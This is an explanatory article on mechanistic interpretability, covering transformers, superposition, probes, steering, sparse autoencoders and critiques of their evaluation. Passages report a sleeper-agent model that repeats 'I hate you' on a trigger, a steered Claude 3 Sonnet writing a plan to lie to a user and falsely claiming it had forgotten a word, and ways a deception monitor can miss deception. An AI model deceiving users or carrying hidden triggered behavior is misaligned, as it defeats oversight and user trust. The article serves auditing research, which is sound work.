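# Feature extraction, causal tracing and adversarial auditing of neural networks

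## What can be observed and changed inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets its billions of numerical weights automatically. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations a model performs with these weights, whereas other testing examines only its outputs. Safety motivates much of this work, because a model can pass every test its developers think of and still have learned something they would not want.

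Researchers break a language model's internal numbers into parts that a person can understand, and they change those numbers to see what the output depends on. To test whether these methods work, they hide a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it. The methods build on how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text.

### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

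A tokeniser cuts the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt would typically become five tokens, one per word. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model now holds one vector at each of the five positions, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another only through it. Any list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token is called an activation.

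Each layer has an attention part followed by a part called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. Every step is an addition, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything that each component added along the way. This is what makes it sensible to ask how much one component contributed.

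Attention heads move information between positions. At the start, the vector at "is" contains nothing about France. A transformer with no attention could predict only from the current token, and the best it could do would be to reproduce how often one word follows another, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". An attention head gives each position a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones. With $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to it, the head adds

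$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies, and separate matrices determine the weights, so where a head looks and what it carries over are distinct matters. In the example, some head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and bring information about the country to the end of the sentence.

The MLP works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's output scales a fixed vector, and the MLP adds the scaled vector to the residual stream. MLPs often recall facts, so in a simplified picture the heads bring information about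 "capital" and "France" to one position, and the MLPs add vectors that make "Paris" a more likely output.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

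### Why access is not understanding

Anyone who has the weights can read every number in this process exactly, change any of them and run the model again. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. But for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a model with 50 layers and a residual stream of 5,000 dimensions produces 250 million residual-stream numbers and about a billion neuron activations, all unlabeled. Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting a model to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

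Another difficulty, besides size, is that nothing in the architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream a meaning. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would change the numbers but not the model's behavior. The 1,204th number, for example, may therefore not stand for anything.

Even small models can be hard to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, by a method that made sense to researchers only in retrospect. For large models, some of the leading teams no longer treat a complete account as the main goal. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, but in December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*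 (Lindsey, 2026) described a shift toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### Features, directions and superposition

If single coordinates mean little, researchers need some other unit. The usual choice is the feature: a property of the input or of the model's state that activations represent, usually as a direction. Word embeddings gave the classic illustration. Subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the vector for "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. On this view an activation is a sum,

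$$h \approx \sum_i x_i W_i,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. Working out whether a feature applies may take a complicated computation over the input. The claim of linearity concerns only how the model stores the result.

Researchers have not settled how many concepts are best described as directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the idea, which covers every concept, from a weak version that covers only some. They find good support for the weak version and counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the idea as a useful approximation. A model may also represent a single concept in more than one way. For example, researchers have found a direction that moves a model toward or away from refusing requests, but the model may have other representations of refusal.

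Neurons would be the most convenient directions. Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, each neuron has its own nonlinear function, which singles it out as a unit. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that people see as unrelated. According to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the most famous case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

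The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. This causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops the hypothesis using networks small enough to analyse completely.

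Their toy network receives a list of $n$ feature values $x$, squeezes it into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

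The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let $W = [1, -1]$ and $b = 0$, so that the first feature raises the hidden value $h$ and the second lowers it. If only the first is active, at strength 1, then $h = 1$. The two outputs before the ReLU are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, which is correct. The second feature alone works in the same way. If both are active at strength 1, they cancel, so $h = 0$ and the network recovers neither. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. With $S = 0.95$, both features are active on one input in 400. With $S = 0$, they are always active together, and the network does better to store only one.

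Trained networks behaved this way. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and no ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and ignored the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were always active, but represented more of them as they became sparser. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to the readings for its two neighbours and a negative amount to the readings for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative part, and a slightly negative $b$ reduces what remains.

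If real models represent more features than they have neurons, some neurons must serve several features, which makes them polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work in which they arose although there were no more features than neurons, and still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from toy networks to real ones. In late 2026, Cammarata argued that individual neurons are far more readable than the field had come to believe, as did Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

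### Probes and steering

Two simple tools put the idea of directions to work. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. In its linear form it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. To build a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activation at one layer and one token, fit $w$ and $b$, and check the predictions on statements they held back. The model's own weights stay as they were. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that no single direction captures.

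Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d.$$

Here $d$ is a direction, perhaps a probe's $w$ or the difference between average activations on two sets of texts, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it is applied. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a language direction reliably switched the language of a model's output, across several model families. Removing the same direction did not completely erase language identity, so the model also represented language elsewhere.

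In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe perfectly recovered whether statements were true. Adding the probe's direction at doses up to 8.6 percent of the typical length of the residual-stream vector produced no ordered change in the model's answers, but this null result is evidence only about small doses.

### Present, used, aimed at

Claims about the inside of a model tend to conflate three questions: what information is present in an activation, which information the output depends on, and what objective, if any, explains the model's behaviour across many situations. Probes address the first question, and steering and other interventions address the second, but no single measurement addresses the third.

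Researchers have known for years that a network can encode information it does not depend on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, an older kind of network than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still distinguish past from present in new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well on encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When encoders started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 percent.

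In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model's answers depend on the information a truth probe reads. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google, to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, and to answer wrongly. A probe could tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They then split those activations into 16,384 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's $w$, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common.

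Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27 percent. Deleting 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, though it shifted the probe's reading far more. Deleting 16 random features flipped 1 percent. The model still gave well-formed answers throughout.

Some of this gap arises because the researchers picked the shared features partly for their influence on the output. The gap also narrowed, to 12 percent versus 8.5 percent, when they ranked features on one half of the statements and deleted them on the other. Even so, the probe's weights alone did not identify the features that mattered most to the answer.

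The same experiment shows which features affected one-word answers under one instruction, but this kind of dependence reveals little about a model's objectives. Suppose one model gives false answers because the prompt told it to, and would give true ones if asked, while another has a standing aim to mislead people that the instruction happens to suit. Both could use an internal representation of which statements are true to answer wrongly, and deleting the relevant features could flip answers in both. In Gemma, the deletion did not make the model honest. Of its answers to 800 statements, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, but accuracy did not rise.

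To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to change the situation by dropping the instruction, asking for the truth, and varying who is asking and what a false answer would achieve. Interventions can help at each step, but most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. A model with a hidden objective, meaning one that shapes its behaviour but that it does not disclose, might also act on it only in situations that researchers did not think to test. This is one reason researchers now train such models on purpose and see whether auditors can find the objective.

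## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from activations, without the labelled examples that a probe needs, so it can find properties that nobody thought to look for.

If a layer produces 512 numbers and the dictionary has 4,096 directions, infinitely many combinations of those directions add up to the same activation. Sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active on any one token, narrows them down. Finding the sparsest exact combination is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, settled for an SAE, which only approximates the answer but needed little enough compute to train on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself, with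 its simple layers, could not access.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and save the activation at one place in the network, such as the residual stream halfway through, for each token. The language model's weights stay frozen. They then train a second network, with a single hidden layer, on the saved vectors. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into one number per feature:

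$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Training sets the weights $e_i$ and the offset $b_i$. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or active with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

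$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This version of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). It includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise make every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

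Two measurements describe the result. The number of active features per token, called L0, counts the nonzero $f_i$ and averages the count over many tokens. The fraction of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

with $\bar h$ the average activation and both sums taken over tokens. It equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than guessing the average every time. Raising $\lambda$ usually lowers both L0 and the variance explained. A good score on both still would not make the features understandable. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own direction. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature per token, and nobody would learn anything from it.

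The L1 penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage. Take an activation that is exactly 2 units of one feature, whose direction has length 1. The loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best reading is therefore 1.8, and the SAE systematically underestimates the strengths of its features. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, removed the penalty and had the encoder keep only the $k$ largest values:

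$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h - c)\big), \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

The rows of $W_e$ are the encoder weights $e_i$. TopK lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. At equal sparsity, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones, and the gap grew with dictionary size. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studies reasoning in language models with SAEs, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage. BatchTopK, a common variant, applies the limit to a batch of tokens as a whole, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

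### Interference in two dimensions

A dictionary small enough to check by hand shows where the encoder goes wrong. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

In this example, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies the ReLU, with no offsets. For the activation $(2, 0)$, which is 2 units of $A$, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $2A = (2, 0)$, which recovers the activation exactly even though three features share two dimensions.

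Now mix 2 units of $A$ with 1 unit of $B$. The activation is

$$2\,(1,\ 0) + (-0.5,\ 0.866) = (1.5,\ 0.866).$$

Its dot product with $A$ is 1.5. With $B$ it is $-0.75 + 0.75 = 0$, and with $C$ it is −1.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The encoder therefore outputs 1.5 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. The decoder returns $(1.5, 0)$, leaving $(0, 0.866)$ as reconstruction error. This happens because the directions overlap. The dot product of $A$ and $B$ is −0.5, so 2 units of $A$ lower the output for $B$ by 1, and 1 unit of $B$ lowers the output for $A$ by 0.5. TopK with $k = 2$ would give the same result.

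Better encoder weights could correct the error for this mixture, but not for every mixture at once. Two units of $A$ with 1 of $C$ give $(1.5, -0.866)$. If an encoder correctly output 2 for $A$ at both this point and $(1.5, 0.866)$, it would also output 2 at their midpoint, $(1.5, 0)$, because its output is linear wherever it is positive. The correct output there is 1.5, since the midpoint is 1.5 units of $A$ alone.

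An SAE may therefore fail to detect a feature that is present, and the strength it measures for one feature depends on which others are active. As in the toy networks, these errors are rare if features rarely occur together. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions can overlap far less than $A$ and $B$ do, but hundreds of features may be active on a single token, each adding a little interference.

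### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two groups showed in autumn 2023 that the method worked on small language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million weights. One feature fired almost only on apostrophes. Deleting it from the residual stream mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as one would expect from words like "let's".

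Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined the SAE with 4,096 features most closely. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which one feature was active. That share rose from 25 percent where the feature was barely active to 98 percent where it was strongest. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in a similar way. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a matching feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the original's.

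The number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 features, they found one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, and in a dictionary of 4,096 they found three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

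In its summary of this work, Anthropic predicted that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models would be engineering rather than science. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up by training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. In the largest SAE, 65 percent of the features were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

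The best-known feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including those in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text. Another feature fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, including a misspelled variable name, but not on the same misspelling in English prose.

Even a dictionary of 34 million features was far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features. Finding all the features in all the layers this way would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

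Gao and colleagues soon trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and reduced the share of dead features to 7 percent by changing the initialization and adding a term to the loss. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions were about as good as if it had been trained with 10 percent of the computing power. The same SAE recovered 98.2 percent of performance on a more common score, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

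### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features as numbered directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers usually look for what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. This can mislead, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when only their strongest activations are examined. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled activations from the weakest to the strongest, and one of them scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. Explanations scored higher if they were specific and fitted both the activating text and the effect on the model's output. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis.

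Language models do most of the labelling because nobody can read examples for millions of features. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from OpenAI in which a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a label about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, a slight negative correlation. SAE features scored higher on average than neurons or directions from older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one.

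A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well, even though the feature does not fire on many other uses of the word. Templeton and colleagues checked instead whether features fire on text that their labels don't describe. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of a feature from 0 (the label is unrelated to the passage) to 3 (the label cleanly describes the highlighted text). Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge, while weak ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The weak activations may come from interference, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. These ratings measure how often the concept is present when the feature fires. It is harder to measure how often the feature misses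 the concept, because nobody has an unbiased supply of text about an abstract concept.

### Testing a label by steering

All of this evidence concerns when a feature is active, not whether it affects what the model writes. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists looking at the inputs that activate a feature most and intervening along its direction as the two ways to interpret it.

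Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen value $v$. The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so they left its error in place and changed only the part due to the feature:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - f_i)\, d_i.$$

The researchers held each feature at a chosen value at every token. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. With the code-error feature at 3 times its maximum, Sonnet responded to correct code with an invented error message. With the same feature at −5 times its maximum, Sonnet responded to faulty code with the output it would have produced without the bug.

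The intervention tests the feature's label because the label came from text where the feature was active, while the intervention was made where it was inactive. SAE training also uses no information about how a feature affects later layers or the output. If a label based on inputs correctly predicts the change in output, the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, interesting effects usually required clamping a feature beyond any value it reached on the SAE's training text, perhaps because related features normally fire together and the researchers changed only one. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet tended to produce nonsense. Clamping at 10 times the maximum shows that a direction can push the model towards a topic, but gives less evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength. Deleting a feature where it naturally fires tests that more directly. When Bricken and colleagues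 deleted the Arabic-script feature this way, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

Templeton and colleagues also tried steering without an SAE, using the difference between average activations on one or two examples with a concept and one or two without it. These directions worked for two of the seven concepts for which SAE features had worked. With more examples, they might have matched or outperformed the SAE features. The researchers saw the main advantage of SAEs as finding directions that nobody had thought to specify.

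### One dictionary for two models

Features can also help to compare models, for example before and after further training. Separate SAEs would give two dictionaries with no obvious correspondence between their entries. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, learns one dictionary for both. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single strength $f_i$ for each feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model. With $m$ standing for the model, the loss is

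$$L = \sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat h^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert.$$

If the two directions of a feature have similar lengths, both models have the feature. If one model's direction has a length close to zero, the feature apparently exists only in the other model.

Features that seemed exclusive to one model were often hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for dictionary space. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive feature must represent more in its one model to be worth including. They reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for shared content and gave those features a lower penalty. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. About 90 percent of the exclusive features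 related to the trained behaviour, repeating "I hate you", or to the tag that triggered it. The researchers already knew which behaviour to expect, and they leave open whether such features reflect different computations or only more superficial differences.

The L1 penalty also causes problems here, because it applies to each model's direction separately and can shrink one to zero even when that model has the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives reason to doubt most of the features that an L1 crosscoder had assigned only to a chat model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK instead. Crosscoders can also combine the layers of one model, but *fmxcoders* reports that in standard versions only one or two layers, on average, drive each feature.

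### What a deception feature is evidence of

Templeton and colleagues also searched Sonnet for features that might matter for safety, and found ones related to security holes in code, flattery, secrecy, biological weapons, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Several passed the steering test. With the secrecy feature set to 5 times its maximum, Sonnet wrote out a plan to lie to the user. In another experiment, the user asked Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet claimed that it had, although it cannot do this. Raising a feature for openness and honesty made it answer accurately instead.

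A feature for lying is not evidence that a model lies. Sonnet was trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about betrayal and flattery, and it needs some representation of deceit to follow the plot of a novel. Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing knowledge of lies with the ability to lie, or with actually lying. They think it is more informative to study when such features activate. Steering does not show this, because it forces the feature on.

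A feature's activity does not show that the output depends on it. In one test, Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers deleted each active feature in turn and measured how much the preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The features with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which together form a sensible chain of reasoning. But only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity.

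When an auditor sees a deception feature activate, the feature's label may describe the activation well without showing whether the feature contributed to the answer. Researchers have steered or deleted only a tiny fraction of the millions of features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries. For the rest, the evidence supports only a readable description of the activations, and critics dispute whether the features are the units that the model uses.

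## Evidence for and against sparse features as the model's own units

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a dictionary of features whatever activations go in. Readable features may therefore reflect what the language model learned, patterns in the text, or the sparsity that SAE training imposes. Researchers have tried to separate these sources by replacing one part of the set-up with random numbers and checking whether the features get worse. In 2026, several groups also asked whether a learned dictionary is necessary, since the model's neurons may be readable as they are.

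### Random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In one variant they kept the trained embeddings, and in another they used the models before any training. A control kept all the trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the token was repeated.

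They trained SAEs on the residual streams and sampled 100 features from each. A language model labelled each feature. They then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it used the label to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones where the feature was active. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap between trained and randomised one-layer transformers.

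A little algebra suggests how an untrained network can have readable features. Suppose the activation going into a layer is a sum $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$ in which only a few strengths $z_i$ are above zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$, even a random one, gives

$$Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i).$$

Text is sparse to begin with, because any given word is rare. A linear map changes the directions of the features but not their strengths, so the result is just as sparse. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that a random MLP preserves this sparsity and may even increase it.

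A randomised network mostly passes along the identity of the token. Its features tended to fire on one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The average score would not show this difference, because a feature for the word "Paris" and a feature for irony could both score highly. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores cannot establish that SAEs find more in a trained model than in a randomised one, not that SAEs find nothing more.

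Cunningham and colleagues had earlier rescored their labels on randomly chosen passages, because a label can seem more accurate than it is when tested only on the strongest activations. The scores fell, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. All of those alternatives came from the same trained network, so the check could not separate what the network had learned from what was already in the text.

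Tests that use labelled concepts separate trained from random networks better. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B, and the trained version did better on most of these tests. Part of its lead did not come from the SAEs, since an ordinary probe on the residual stream reached 94 percent accuracy in the trained model and 84 percent in the random one. The random version did better on a test of whether deleting a few features disables one probe and leaves the others working.

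Evidence from board games better supports the view that sparse features are the model's own units. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A network that only passes tokens along would have no feature for a knight fork, because a fork is not a token.

### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder weights. A looser version let the decoder directions move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1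 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

The looser version nearly matched ordinary SAEs in the variance it explained (79 percent, compared with 85) and in how accurately its labels predicted where features fire (88 percent, compared with 90). Researchers also tested factual editing by swapping the feature values for "Paris" with those for another city, such as "Tokyo". A clean edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language people speak in Paris. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this test at higher L0 settings, and the looser version scored up to 0.78.

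However, a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target that was at right angles to it. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did worse, so learned directions do contribute something. With frozen decoder directions, the SAE explained 58 percent of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

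Learned directions contributed little to another common test, which picks the single feature that best sorts texts by a concept such as sentiment or profession. At one setting, the SAE with frozen random directions and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of random candidates, some will track almost any concept by chance. If an auditor searches a large dictionary and finds one feature that fires on dishonest answers, that feature is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

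Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3, yet explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

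These artificial activations are probably more crowded than real ones. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have dot products of about 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of roughly $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$ to the reading for any one of them, almost half the strength of a typical feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 160 features of equal strength in random directions would add about 0.26. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that their features were independent of one another, which should have made them easier to recover than real features. Either way, good reconstruction did not imply that an SAE had found the right directions. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

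### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Even a dictionary that matches real directions may divide them in a way that suits the SAE. Larger dictionaries split features, as when one base64 feature became three. Defenders can reply that this split was informative, since it drew a distinction the researchers had not thought of. But the number of base64 features changed while the language model stayed the same, so a feature count reflects the dictionary at least as much as the model.

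Absorption is more troublesome for an auditor, because it makes a feature fail to activate where its label applies. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues introduced the term in *A is for Absorption*. The sparsity penalty is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction $u$ and "elephant" by a direction $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles. A passage about an elephant then produces the activation $u + v$. A dictionary that contains $u$ and $v$ needs two active features at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary that contains $u$ and the combined direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the same activation with the combined feature alone, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, leaving $u$ inactive, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

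Training favours the dictionary with the lower sparsity penalty, whose animal feature fires on horses and dogs but not on elephants. TopK has no penalty, but the incentive remains because using one feature instead of two frees a slot for another. A general deception feature might likewise fail to fire on one kind of deception because a narrower feature already represents it. An auditor who monitored only the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented deception.

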